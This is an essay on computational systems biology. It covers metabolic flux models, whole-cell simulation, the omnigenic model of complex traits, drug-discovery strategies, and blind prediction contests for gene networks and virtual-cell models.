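maximise c · v, subject to S · v = 0 and aᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ bᵢ

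Here v is the list of fluxes. The matrix S has a row for each compound and a column for each reaction, and each entry is the number of molecules of that compound the reaction makes (positive) or uses up (negative). The condition S · v = 0 means the cell makes every compound exactly as fast as it uses it. The bounds aᵢ and bᵢ limit each flux. The weights c define the quantity to maximise, which is usually the flux through an artificial "biomass reaction" that consumes the ingredients of a new cell in the right proportions.

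A toy cell with four reactions is small enough to solve by hand. It takes up a sugar, A, and turns it into a building block, B, by either of two routes.

| Flux | Reaction | Limits | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | takes up A | 0 to 10 | +1 | 0 |
| v₂ | turns one A into two B | 0 to 6 | −1 | +2 |
| v₃ | turns one A into one B | 0 to 10 | −1 | +1 |
| v₄ | turns B into new cell | 0 or more | 0 | −1 |

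The last two columns are the matrix S turned on its side. They give two equations:

v₁ − v₂ − v₃ = 0

2v₂ + v₃ − v₄ = 0

Two equations cannot fix four unknowns, so many combinations of fluxes are possible. The model's solution is the combination that maximizes growth, where growth is v₄ = 2v₂ + v₃. The v₂ route gives more B for each A, so growth is fastest when v₂ is at its limit of 6 and the remaining 4 units of sugar go through v₃. Growth is then 2 × 6 + 4 = 16. To delete a reaction, a researcher sets both of its bounds to zero and solves the problem again.

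| Reaction deleted | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | Growth (v₄) | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 100% |
| v₂ | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 62.5% |
| v₃ | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 75% |
| v₂ and v₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| v₁ or v₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The model predicts that v₁ and v₄ are essential. It also predicts a strong negative genetic interaction between the two middle reactions. Deleting them separately reduces growth to 0.625 and 0.75 of normal, so the expected growth of the double mutant is 0.625 × 0.75, or 47 per cent of normal, but the model predicts no growth.

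Real models contain thousands of reactions, but a computer solves them by the same logic in moments. Orth and colleagues give a model of *E. coli* a realistic supply of glucose and as much oxygen as it can use, and it predicts a growth rate of 1.65 per hour, so the population doubles about every 25 minutes. With oxygen uptake set to zero, the rate falls to 0.47 and the doubling time rises to about 88 minutes. Both predictions agree well with experiments. The calculation is also fast enough to simulate large numbers of double knockouts. One of their worked examples deletes each of the 9,180 possible pairs among 136 *E. coli* genes.

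Models have predicted essential genes well from the start. In 2000 Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson compared an early *E. coli* model's predictions with published experiments on mutants, and the predictions were right in 68 of 79 cases. In 2017 Jonathan Monk, Palsson and colleagues tested a model with 1,515 genes against knockouts grown on 16 foods and reported 93.4 per cent accuracy. These figures make the models look somewhat better than they are, because most genes are dispensable. If a fifth of the genes are essential on some food, a model that predicted every gene was dispensable would be right 80 per cent of the time.

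The models make mistakes in both directions. Some mutants die even though the model finds a detour for them, for instance because the real cell never switches on the genes that the detour needs. Ordinary flux balance analysis does not account for gene regulation. Other mutants live even though the model finds no way for them to grow, often because the map lacks a reaction. Biologists use programs to search for the missing reaction that would best explain the mutant's survival. In 2023 David Bernstein and colleagues traced many of the *E. coli* model's errors to vitamins and similar compounds. The simulations treated these compounds as unavailable to the mutants, but in the experiments the mutants had probably obtained some from neighbouring cells or kept some from earlier growth.

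The assumption that a cell maximises its growth can also be wrong. A new mutant has had no time to evolve towards its new optimum, and even a normal cell may never have needed to grow fast on an unusual food. In 2002 Rafael Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson found that *E. coli* grew more slowly on glycerol than the model predicted. They kept the bacteria on glycerol for about 700 generations, and growth rose to roughly the predicted rate. I count this among the best evidence for the method, because the model had predicted the outcome of evolution.

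Different routes can also give the same predicted growth rate. Suppose v₃ made two B from each A, as v₂ does. The toy cell would then grow at 20 with anywhere from 0 to 6 units of its sugar going through v₂, and the model would give no reason to prefer one split to another. Orth and colleagues note that large networks often have such ties. The method cannot predict the concentrations of compounds or anything that happens before the cell reaches a steady state.

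Flux balance analysis still depends on known pathways, even though it doesn't need reaction rates. Every column of S is a reaction that some biochemist worked out, often by the methods of Beadle and Tatum, and the predictions are good because that work was more complete for metabolism than for any other part of the cell.

### Simulating a whole bacterium

In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) went beyond metabolism and tried to simulate everything known about one cell, from its birth to its division. The cell was *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite of the human urogenital tract with only 525 genes. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, it also has far fewer genes of unknown function than *E. coli*. Even for this simple organism, the program was nearly 3,000 pages long.

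The team divided the cell into 28 submodels and chose a method for each, because no single kind of mathematics suited every process. They modelled metabolism with flux balance analysis and protein breakdown as a series of random events. The submodels share 16 groups of variables, which record properties such as the number of each molecule, the state of the chromosome and the shape of the cell. For each simulated second, the program allocates the available molecules among the submodels, runs each one separately, and adds up the changes. It repeats this thousands of times until the cell divides.

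The scheme assumes that processes hardly affect one another within a second. In *The Sum of the Parts*, Gross (2013) describes such assumptions as heuristics, which make a problem manageable but may hide some of its complexity. Because the assumptions are written down here, others can change them.

The model draws on more than 900 publications and over 1,900 measured parameters, many of them from other organisms, because *M. genitalium* is hard to grow and study. Combining the measurements in one model revealed that some contradicted each other. For example, the published figure for the DNA in a cell was less than a third of the calculated weight of one chromosome.

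Some of the simulated cells' behaviour was not built into any submodel. The time they took to begin copying their DNA varied by 64 per cent and the copying time by 38 per cent, yet the length of the whole cell cycle varied by only 9 per cent. No gene in the model controls that length. Karr and colleagues found that cells that started late had more time to stockpile the building blocks of DNA, so they copied it faster. They predicted that real cells would do the same, which others would have to test.

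The team then deleted each gene in turn, in about 3,000 simulations. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports that simulating one cell takes about a day on one processor core, so these runs would have taken over three weeks on the team's 128 cores. The model agreed with laboratory results on which genes are essential 79 per cent of the time. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* counts 382 of the 525 genes as essential, so guessing "essential" for every gene would be right about 73 per cent of the time. The model's match with the experiments is far too close to be due to chance, but it is only modestly better than that guess.

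The simulations did show how each mutant dies, which a list of essential genes cannot. Cells without certain metabolic genes could make none of their main components. Cells without certain genes for making RNA or protein grew almost normally at first, then slowed as their existing proteins ran down, in some cases only after more than one generation. Other mutants grew well but could not divide.

The errors were even more informative. The team measured the growth of 12 mutant strains and found that about two thirds of the predictions held. One of the failed predictions was that cells would die without *lpdA*, a gene for part of an enzyme complex that helps to extract energy from food. The cells survived, though they grew slowly, so something else had to be doing the gene's job, but less well. The team searched the genome and found *nox*, whose protein resembles the missing one and does related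 chemistry. According to the model, Nox would need to work at only about 5 per cent of its top speed to keep the mutant growing at the observed rate. This would be a case of degeneracy, although the evidence was indirect.

In two other strains, the model had the right backup enzyme but the wrong speed for it. Karr and colleagues lowered the speed until the simulated mutant grew as slowly as the real one, and found that only a narrow range of speeds also let the normal cell grow at its proper rate. The original values came from distantly related species, and the new ones were close to measurements from nearer relatives. In 2013 the same group used more of these mismatches to predict the speeds of particular enzymes, and confirmed the predictions in the laboratory.

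Later simulations covered other bacteria. In 2020 Derek Macklin, Markus Covert and colleagues published a simulation of *E. coli* that included 1,214 genes, fewer than half of the bacterium's genes with known functions. They used it mainly to check whether published measurements were consistent with each other. The measured output of the cell's ribosomes, for instance, was too low to produce the measured growth rate. Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group simulated JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that biologists had stripped down to 493 genes. By 2025 the group could simulate its full cell cycle of about 100 minutes, including division, and track the positions of its molecules in three dimensions.

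Whole-cell simulation depends on pathway knowledge more than any other method here. It predicts growth, division and the amount of each molecule, but it leaves out whatever biologists have not yet discovered. In the 2012 model, roughly half of the energy the cell produced went unused, either because real cells waste it or because the model lacked the processes that use it. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction* describes a complete simulation as unrealistic while so many genes have no known function. Researchers later tried to avoid this problem by fitting machine-learned cell models directly to data.

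### Thousands of small effects

Human geneticists could not list the reactions behind height or schizophrenia, but they could compare people. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) measures a trait in thousands of people and reads their DNA at around a million places where people commonly differ by a single letter. For each such variant, it fits a line

y = μ + βx + error

where y is the trait, x is the number of copies of the variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β is the effect of one copy. With a million tests, many variants will look important by luck, so geneticists usually accept only those with a probability below 5 in 100 million. People also inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. A hit therefore marks a region of the genome, and the variant that matters may be some distance away.

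Geneticists had argued about such traits a century earlier. Mendel's followers studied traits that come in distinct kinds, and their opponents doubted that separate genes could explain something as continuous as height. In 1918 Ronald Fisher showed that they could if many genes each had a small effect, but he did not say how many. In 1999 a study of autism concluded that at least 15 places in the genome must be involved, a striking number at the time (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, *An expanded view of complex traits*, 2017).

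In the first large studies, which appeared from about 2006, even the strongest hits had small effects. Together, the hits explained only a fraction of the heritability, the part of a trait's variation that is due to genetic differences. Geneticists called the unexplained part the "missing heritability". Most of it turned out to be in common variants whose individual effects were too small to pass the significance threshold.

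Genetic variants too weak to detect individually can together explain a substantial share of the variation in a trait. A variant carried by a share p of chromosomes adds 2p(1 − p)β² to the trait's variance, where β is the effect of each copy. The median significant variant for height has an effect of 1.43 mm. If half of all chromosomes carry it, it adds about 1 mm² to a total variance of around 4,200 mm² (a standard deviation of 65 mm), or 0.024 per cent. A 2014 study found 697 significant regions, and 697 variants of this size would explain about 17 per cent of the variation in height, close to the 16 per cent the study reported. If 100,000 variants each had a tenth of this effect, each would explain a hundredth as much, too little for a study of that size to detect, but together they would explain 24 per cent.

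Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height. As a check, they tested whether the direction of each variant's effect in the large study held in a separate sample. The direction tended to hold, even for variants that had shown no sign of significance. They concluded that most 100,000-letter stretches of DNA contain something that affects height. Schizophrenia looked similar. Pritchard (2018) reports in *Omnigenic architecture of human complex traits* that the 108 regions known from a 2014 study accounted for only about a tenth of the explained variance.

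Most of the variants associated with complex traits lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, and presumably act by changing how much of a protein the cell makes. They were also not concentrated in the pathways researchers expected. In schizophrenia, variants near genes active in the brain contributed a good deal, and variants near genes active only elsewhere contributed little or nothing. But genes active in most tissues, including the brain, contributed more in total than genes specific to the brain. When Boyle and colleagues sorted genes by function, the largest category contributed the most. It consisted of genes for proteins that bind other proteins, which do a very wide range of jobs.

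A geneticist can predict a trait from all this without knowing what any of the genes do, by adding up a person's variants, each weighted by its effect:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

However, the weights may hold only for people like those in the study. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants linked to height. These explained about 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, who made up most of the sample, but only 10 to 20 per cent among others. A score also doesn't explain how a person grows. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* notes that geneticists can't readily identify the mechanisms that link most of their hits to the trait. Researchers who study language models only through their behaviour are in a similar position.

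### Core genes and peripheral genes

Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain the spread. In this model, a modest number of core genes affect a trait directly. All the other genes active in the relevant tissue are peripheral, and they affect the trait only by changing the activity of core genes through the cell's regulatory network. This network is so densely connected that almost any active gene is a few steps from a core gene and has some effect on it, however slight.

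Each peripheral gene has a small effect, but there may be a hundred or more of them for every core gene. Suppose that a trait has 10 core genes, each adding 1 unit of variance, and 1,000 peripheral genes, each with a fifth of a core gene's effect. Variance is proportional to the square of the effect, so each peripheral gene adds 0.04 units. The core genes would contribute 10 units in total and the peripheral genes 40, so four fifths of the heritability would come from genes with no direct role in the trait.

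In its strongest form, the model predicts that any variant that changes a gene's activity in the relevant tissue should have some effect on the disease. It also suggests that the same variant will affect many unrelated traits, simply because those traits depend on the same cells.

Several geneticists objected within months, and Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) replied to them in *The Omnigenic Model*. Nancy Cox and Barbara Franke thought that the word "polygenic" already covered the idea. Boyle, Li and Pritchard answered that people used it for anything from 20 genes to all of them. Xin He pointed out how little anyone knew about long-range effects in cellular networks, and they agreed. He also suggested that variants might shift the state of the whole cell without acting through particular core genes, which they accepted as a plausible alternative. Elliot Gershon and Ney Alliey-Rodriguez suspected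 that a diagnosis such as schizophrenia lumps several diseases together, which would make its genetics look more complicated than they are. That may well be true, but combining a few simple diseases would not implicate most of the genome.

The hardest question was what makes a gene "core". Under Boyle and colleagues' definition, once you know the sequence and activity of all the core genes, information about the peripheral genes doesn't help you predict the trait any better. This is precise, but nobody could apply it in 2017, and until someone can, a defender of the model can call any gene that doesn't fit peripheral. In 2018 Naomi Wray, Peter Visscher and colleagues questioned whether common diseases have a small core. They thought that many small effects should be expected in robust systems with several backups, and that a search for core genes should not guide research.

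Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) made the omnigenic model more precise in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*. A variant acts in *cis* if it changes the activity of a nearby gene, and in *trans* if it changes the activity of a distant one. *Trans* effects account for around 70 per cent of the heritable variation in gene activity, but individual ones are very hard to detect, which suggests that they are numerous and weak. If peripheral genes influence core genes in this way, many variants across the genome should each have a small effect on a trait. *Transcripts with high distal heritability mediate genetic effects on complex metabolic traits* supports this part of the model, because most of the trait-related differences in gene activity in its data came from distant variants.

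*GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, which also comes from supporters of the model, tested it on traits whose biology was already well understood. One was the blood level of urate, a waste product. Many of the strongest hits were near genes that were predictable from the known pathways, such as those for transporting urate. Yet thousands of other variants, spread over the genome, accounted for most of the heritability. The model predicts this pattern, and imprecise diagnosis is unlikely to explain it because urate is a single chemical. The result doesn't show that the scattered variants act through the core genes.

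Other evidence suggests that "omnigenic" goes too far. Yengo and colleagues' 12,111 variants accounted for nearly all of the heritability of height that common variants can explain, and they fell in regions that cover about 21 per cent of the genome, which is a large share for one trait but not most of the genome. The variants were densest near genes known to affect growth. Chagoyen, Ranea and Pazos (2019), in *Applications of molecular networks in biomedicine*, report that even when a disease such as autism involves hundreds or thousands of genes, those genes tend to cluster in a limited number of network modules. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* likewise argues that modules limit how far an effect can spread. The rare, damaging variants in schizophrenia also point to particular pathways, mostly at the connections between nerve cells.

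Researchers can therefore predict a trait from DNA without knowing the pathways, but they need that knowledge to choose which associated variants to study or target with treatments. The most strongly associated variants and the rare, damaging ones are better candidates for this, even though they explain little of the heritability.

### Finding drugs with and without a target

Drug developers face the same choice. In target-based discovery, they pick a molecule they believe drives the disease and look for a compound that acts on it, as the chemists who developed imatinib did. In phenotypic screening, they test many compounds on cells or animals and keep those that produce the change they want, whether or not they know why.

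In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony compared how many new drugs had come from phenotypic screening and from target-based work. US regulators approved 259 new drugs from 1999 to 2008, and 75 of them were first in class, meaning that they acted in a new way. Fifty of these were small molecules, which chemists can make in bulk and which are usually taken as pills. Phenotypic screening had produced 28 of the 50 and target-based work 17, although the industry had put most of its effort into targets. Among the 164 drugs that followed an existing one, target-based work had produced 83 and phenotypic screening 30. This makes sense, because the first drug has already shown that the target is worth pursuing.

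In 2014, Jörg Eder, Richard Sedrani and Christian Wiesmann of the drug company Novartis published a recount with almost the opposite result.

| | 2011 count | 2014 recount |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules found through a target | 17 | 45 |
| Biologics (antibodies and other proteins) | 25, counted separately | 33, counted as target-based |
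| Found without a target | 28, all called phenotypic | 33, of which 8 called phenotypic |
| Other | 5 | 2 |

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers defined "phenotypic". Swinney and Anthony applied the term to any discovery made without a target. Eder and his colleagues reserved it for tests of large numbers of mostly random compounds. They classed 25 of their 33 cases as "chemocentric" instead, because the developers had started from a compound already known to have an effect. Nitisinone, for example, treats a rare inherited metabolic disease and comes from a family of weedkillers whose side effects had revealed how they worked.

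The recount also classes biologics as target-based, which is reasonable because an antibody is designed to bind a particular protein. Biologics make up 33 of the 78 target-based drugs. Without them, and under the broad definition, target-based drugs still outnumber the others by 45 to 33. The five extra years must explain much of the remaining difference. The median time from the first published idea to approval was 20 years for drugs found with a target and 25 for those found without one. Companies could not work on targets systematically until gene cloning spread in the mid-1980s, so many of the drugs approved around 2000 originated before companies had much choice of method. All but four of the drugs found without a target originated before 1985.

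The 2011 count can show that researchers discovered many important drugs without knowing the target, and the 2014 recount can show that target-based work was productive once it had had time. Neither can show which approach is more likely to succeed today, because neither includes failed projects, and nobody knew how many projects of each kind companies had run. Given 17 target-based drugs and 28 phenotypic ones, a phenotypic project would have been about 16 times as likely to succeed if companies had run ten target-based projects for every phenotypic one, but less than twice as likely if they had run equal numbers.

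Researchers who use a phenotypic screen predict that a compound will do in patients what it did in the dish. The prediction depends on whether the dish resembles the disease, and choosing a good one takes some knowledge of biology, though not of a whole pathway. The screen doesn't explain how a compound works, but it can help researchers find out. Chemists found the hepatitis C drug daclatasvir by testing compounds on cells in which the virus's genetic material was copying itself. They learned that the compounds acted on a viral protein called NS5A only when resistant copies appeared with mutations in the gene for that protein. NS5A has no known enzyme activity to measure, so a company choosing targets from a pathway map would probably have passed it over.

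## 2006 to 2026: blind prediction tests and the dispute over success

By the mid-2000s biologists had dozens of programs for inferring a gene-regulation network from measurements of gene activity. Developers mostly tested these programs on data they chose themselves, so a biologist with new data had little reason to prefer one program to another. *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks* recounts that Gustavo Stolovitzky, Don Monroe and Andrea Califano started DREAM, the Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods, in 2006. Its organisers run contests in which every team gets the same data and nobody sees the correct answer until after the deadline. *Computational Modeling and Reverse Engineering to Reveal Dominant Regulatory Interactions* describes the aim as an objective comparison of each method's strengths and weaknesses.

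### Inferring networks without seeing the answers

A contest of this kind needs a network that the organisers know and the teams do not. *Reconstructing nonlinear dynamic models of gene regulation using stochastic sampling* describes one early round, in which the organisers used a five-gene network that bioengineers had designed and inserted into yeast. Teams had to work out the links between the genes from two series of measurements, one taken every three minutes and the other every five.

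The fifth contest, in 2010, was much larger. It combined a simulated network with real data from two bacteria and from yeast, for which the answer key came from earlier experiments. In the *E. coli* data, 334 possible regulators and about 4,500 genes gave about 1.5 million possible links, of which the answer key contained only about 2,000. *TIGRESS*, a paper by one of the competing teams, reports that contestants knew which genes made transcription factors but learned only afterwards which data were simulated and which species the rest came from.

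If a transcription factor controls a gene, their activity should tend to change together, so the simplest methods rank pairs by how strongly they correlate. But if X activates Y and Y activates Z, then X and Z also rise together, even though X does not control Z directly. The TIGRESS program instead searches for the few factors that together best predict a gene's activity. If Y already accounts for Z, adding X does not improve the prediction, so the program leaves X out. It repeats the search at least 1,000 times on random parts of the data and gives higher ranks to the factors it selects most often.

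Daniel Marbach, James Costello and colleagues published the results in 2012. They compared 35 methods, 29 from the contestants and six standard ones. The table gives the scores of GENIE3, the overall winner, on the three networks with a usable answer key. The second column is the chance that a random real link ranks above a random false one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Average precision is roughly the share of real links among a method's predictions, averaged down its ranked list.

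| Data | Real link ranks above false one | Average precision | Place of the pooled list among the 35 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 82% | 29% | 1st |
| *E. coli* | 62% | 9% | 3rd |
| Yeast | 52% | 2% | 6th |

On yeast, the best method in the contest did little better than guessing. One likely reason is that yeast often activates a transcription factor by modifying the protein, which doesn't show up in the activity of the factor's own gene. The simulation didn't include such modifications. The yeast answer key also relied partly on where factors bind, so it probably contained false links, which lower every method's score.

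No method did best on all the data. Correlation methods were better at finding feed-forward loops, in which X acts on Z directly as well as through Y, while regression methods like TIGRESS were better at recognising plain chains, in which X acts on Z only through Y. Marbach and colleagues pooled the methods by averaging the ranks they gave to each link. If one method's bias puts a false link near the top, averaging in the other rankings usually lowers it. The pooled list had the best overall score, though not the best score on every network. Pooling is useful because a biologist with a new organism cannot know in advance which method will suit it. The organisers had noticed in an earlier round that pooling worked well even when they included the weak entries.

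*ComHub* used the same entries to predict which transcription factors control the most genes. Six methods drawn at random together gave at least 85 per cent of the accuracy of all 35. With all 35, the correlation between the predicted and known number of targets was 0.71 on the simulated data but 0.38 in *E. coli*.

Marbach and colleagues also tested 53 new links from the pooled *E. coli* list in the laboratory and confirmed 23. That is far better than picking pairs at random from 1.5 million, so the list is useful for choosing experiments, but as a wiring diagram it would be wrong about more than half of its links.

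### Beating a trivial prediction

Even a correct wiring diagram would not show how much disturbing one gene changes the activity of each of the others. From 2016 biologists could measure this on a large scale with Perturb-seq, which involves disturbing different genes in many thousands of cells and recording each cell's gene activity. Some screens raise a gene's activity, while others lower it without deleting the gene, which is called a knockdown.

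Perturb-seq cannot cover every gene in every kind of cell, so machine-learning researchers tried to predict the results of the missing experiments. Several groups built foundation models, large neural networks that learn general patterns from millions of cells and can then be adapted to a particular task. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines.

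Their main test used a screen of human leukaemia cells in which biologists had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single activations and half of the pairs, then had to predict the other half. One baseline predicted no change from untreated cells. The other added up the measured effects of the two single activations:

Δ_ab = Δ_a + Δ_b

Each Δ is a change in the logarithm of a gene's activity. Adding logarithms multiplies the original quantities, so the sum is the prediction that yeast geneticists use for two genes that act independently. It requires no training and by definition cannot predict a genetic interaction.

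All seven models had larger errors than the additive baseline. The three researchers then examined only the roughly 5,000 cases in which a gene's response to a pair differed clearly from the additive prediction. A trained model should have an advantage in these cases, but none of the models identified them better than the no-change baseline did. In a further test on genes whose disturbance was absent from the training data, no deep-learning model consistently predicted responses better than the average response to disturbing the other genes. A simple linear model did better than the deep ones when it could use data from a screen of a different cell line.

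Henry Miller, Bo Wang and colleagues replied later that year that the usual metrics were miscalibrated. Most disturbances affect only a few genes, so an error summed over all genes mainly depends on how much change a model wrongly predicts in the rest. If a knockdown changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, predicting no change gives a total squared error of 20. A model that gets all 20 changes exactly right but is off by 0.2 on each of the other 980 genes scores worse, with a total of about 39, although a biologist would learn much more from it.

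Miller and colleagues proposed checking, before using any metric, that it scores a repeat of the real experiment much better than an uninformative guess. On metrics that passed, which give more weight to the genes that change, deep-learning models beat the average response. This answers the comparison with uninformative baselines well, but is a weaker answer to the comparison with the additive baseline, which contains real information about both genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also found the same ranking when they scored only the genes that changed most. Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) concludes that biologists now disagree more about how to test the models than about how to build them.

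### The first Virtual Cell Challenge

Valence Labs' *Virtual Cell @ ICLR* describes a field in which each model looks strong on its own developers' test and nobody can tell whether there has been progress. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, responded with an annual contest. *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative* cites as its inspiration CASP, the blind contest in which the AI system AlphaFold showed in 2020 that it could predict protein structures accurately. A "virtual cell" here means a model that can stand in for a Perturb-seq experiment. It need not represent the cell's processes one by one, as a whole-cell simulation does.

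For the first contest, in 2025, Arc knocked down 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, released part of the data for training, and asked teams to predict the rest. More than 300 teams submitted final entries. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025) reports that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines across all the metrics. The winning team, from BioMap Research, had found the same of purely AI-based approaches, so it gave its neural network two simple statistics as extra inputs: how often each gene changed in the training data and the gene's average activity.

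The contest also exposed flaws in its metrics. Arc scored entries on three measures, one of which was the average error across all genes. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on this error, but the rules did not penalise that, so the leading teams ignored the measure. Another measure tested whether a predicted response was closer to the right knockdown than to the others, and teams could raise their score on it by making all their predicted changes larger. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, by gmdbioinformatics, reports that in some cases random data scored higher than the top models after a suitable transformation. One leading entry was named "Leaderboard Hacker", according to *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, by nathanlapierre731428.

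Arc added a separate prize for all-round performance during that contest, and for 2026 it moved to six metrics.

### Borrowing answers from other cells

The second contest was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict the effects of knockdowns in cell lines for which they had data only on untreated cells. The contest required this because many cells that matter in medicine are rare or will not grow in a dish, so biologists cannot run knockdown experiments on them. Teams could train on any other data.

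Arc announced the results in November. The scores below, which combine the six metrics, come from DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026).

| Place | Team | Score | Experiments it drew on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BioInsight AI Lab, at the sequencing company Illumina | 0.4399 | its own atlas of disturbed cells, covering more than 200 cell lines |
| 2 | FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public data sets from 128 studies |
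| 3 | X-team, at the drug company Xaira Therapeutics | 0.3263 | its own and outside screens, more than 37 million cells |

The final test covered 300 knockdowns in three cell lines. Biologists had already published the effects of 277 of them in one other cell line and 298 in two more. The top five teams started from such measurements and adjusted them to the untreated state of the new cells. Illumina's team weighted the earlier experiments using meta-analysis, a statistical method for combining studies. Xaira was the only one of the top three to rely on a large foundation model, and it too combined the model's output with measured knockdowns and corrected it statistically. The sixth-placed team also used public experiments, and the seventh has not fully described its method.

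Illumina's lead of 0.105 is large, since only 0.02 separated second place from seventh. Illumina (2026) credited its atlas in the headline of its announcement. That is plausible, but the company also had its own statistical method, so we cannot tell from the result how much the data alone contributed. FlowState's two members had no laboratory or pretrained model and spent much of their effort making other people's experiments comparable, yet they finished second.

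Small gaps in the ranking mean little. Entrants had to supply simulated single cells as well as average changes, and Arc found that changing how the cells were generated from the same averages could shift a score by 0.004, about twice the gap between third and fourth place.

Arc's analysis also showed that the models had learned what cells have in common but too little of what makes each kind different. Among the ten best models in the practice round, the predicted responses of different cell lines to the same knockdown had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the real experiments. The models also predicted too many changes. A typical knockdown significantly altered 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the award event that the models did not yet add much to what could be seen directly in measurements from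 another cell line.

### A linear model and a language model

The results suggest separating the part of a response that cells share from the part that differs between them. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, do this with BiPert, a model simple enough to fit on an ordinary processor in minutes:

y_pℓ ≈ V_ℓ · U_p

Here y_pℓ is the list of changes in gene activity when biologists knock down gene p in cell line ℓ. U_p is a short list of numbers that describes the knockdown and is the same in every cell line. The matrix V_ℓ converts those numbers into the changes in gene activity in cell line ℓ.

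BiPert normally uses 50 numbers to describe each knockdown, but this simplified example uses two. The first measures general stress and the second slower division, and the knockdown has the values 2 and 1. In one cell line, each unit of stress raises a gene's activity by 0.5 and each unit of slower division lowers it by 0.3, so the model predicts a change of 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.7. In another line, each unit of stress raises the gene's activity by only 0.1, so the model predicts 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1. The model can therefore predict that the same knockdown raises a gene's activity in one cell line and lowers it in another.

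In tests on four cell lines, BiPert's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the measured changes, against 0.38 for COMPASS, an earlier linear method that lets cell lines differ in only one direction. BiPert also did better than State, a deep model from Arc. But BiPert needs data from some knockdowns in the new cell line to estimate V_ℓ, and in this test it had 80 per cent of them, whereas Arc's 2026 contestants had none. With only ten knockdowns, a version of BiPert built for small samples reached 0.355, compared with 0.320 for averaging the other cell lines. With a hundred, the main version reached 0.395. Learning how a cell line differs from others evidently takes many experiments on that line.

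On 1 December 2026 a team led from Google DeepMind presented a large model that did beat the average. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 564 million single-cell profiles, then adapted it with data on 15,905 disturbances, including drugs, immune signals and knockdowns. Before training, they subtracted the average response, so the model had to learn how each case differs from it.

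Repeated experiments never agree perfectly, which limits how well any model can score, so Wang and colleagues report results as a share of the achievable signal. If two runs of an experiment correlated at 0.6, a model that reached 0.3 would have recovered half. Across 32 test settings, CellGemma recovered 49 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for predicting the average response and 31 per cent for the best published model of similar breadth. The developers chose these tests themselves, so a blind contest would be stronger evidence. Still, CellGemma beat the average by a substantial margin, while earlier models of similar breadth did not beat it at all.

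They also used the model to choose experiments. Some thyroid cancers carry too little of a surface protein, GPNMB, for engineered immune cells to recognise them. The team screened 15,000 compounds on the computer for ones that would raise GPNMB levels, then tested candidates that were not in the model's training data. Some increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines. These results support the model only to the extent that the chosen compounds worked more often than randomly picked ones would have.

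### Did systems biology succeed?

Sydney Brenner, the biologist who made the worm *C. elegans* a standard laboratory animal, thought much of this effort was bound to fail. In *Sequences and Consequences* (2010), he argued that systems biologists were trying to solve an inverse problem, deducing how a system works from measurements of its behaviour. Too many models fit the same measurements, and biologists had no theory to narrow the choice. He judged success by whether biologists could find the right mechanism from the data, and he thought the data could at best rule out wrong ones.

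Three genes are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose their activity varies naturally from cell to cell, and a biologist measures it without disturbing the cells.

| Real wiring | What the biologist sees | After a knockdown of B |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | all three vary together | only C changes |
| A ← B → C | all three vary together | A and C change |
| A ← B ← C | all three vary together | only A changes |

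The correlations can be identical in all three cases, so no amount of such data will distinguish them, but a single knockdown will. Brenner's own example, X-ray crystallography, also shows that an inverse problem can be solved once the missing information is added. The detector records the brightness of each spot but not the phase of the waves, and without the phase, many structures fit the data. Crystallographers solve structures anyway by measuring the phases in other ways or using what they already know about molecules.

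The blind test results are consistent with this more qualified version of his argument. Inference from gene activity nearly failed on yeast in the 2010 contest. Sharma and Zelezniak had more success with a narrower inverse problem, identifying which gene had been knocked down in cells from an unfamiliar cell line. Their program compares the cells with the known effects of 1,157 knockdowns in other lines and checks which candidate gene has itself become less active. In four cell lines, the right gene was among its top ten candidates 66 per cent of the time. This works because the program has a finite list of candidates and a record of what each one does, but it doesn't explain the steps between the knockdown and its effects.

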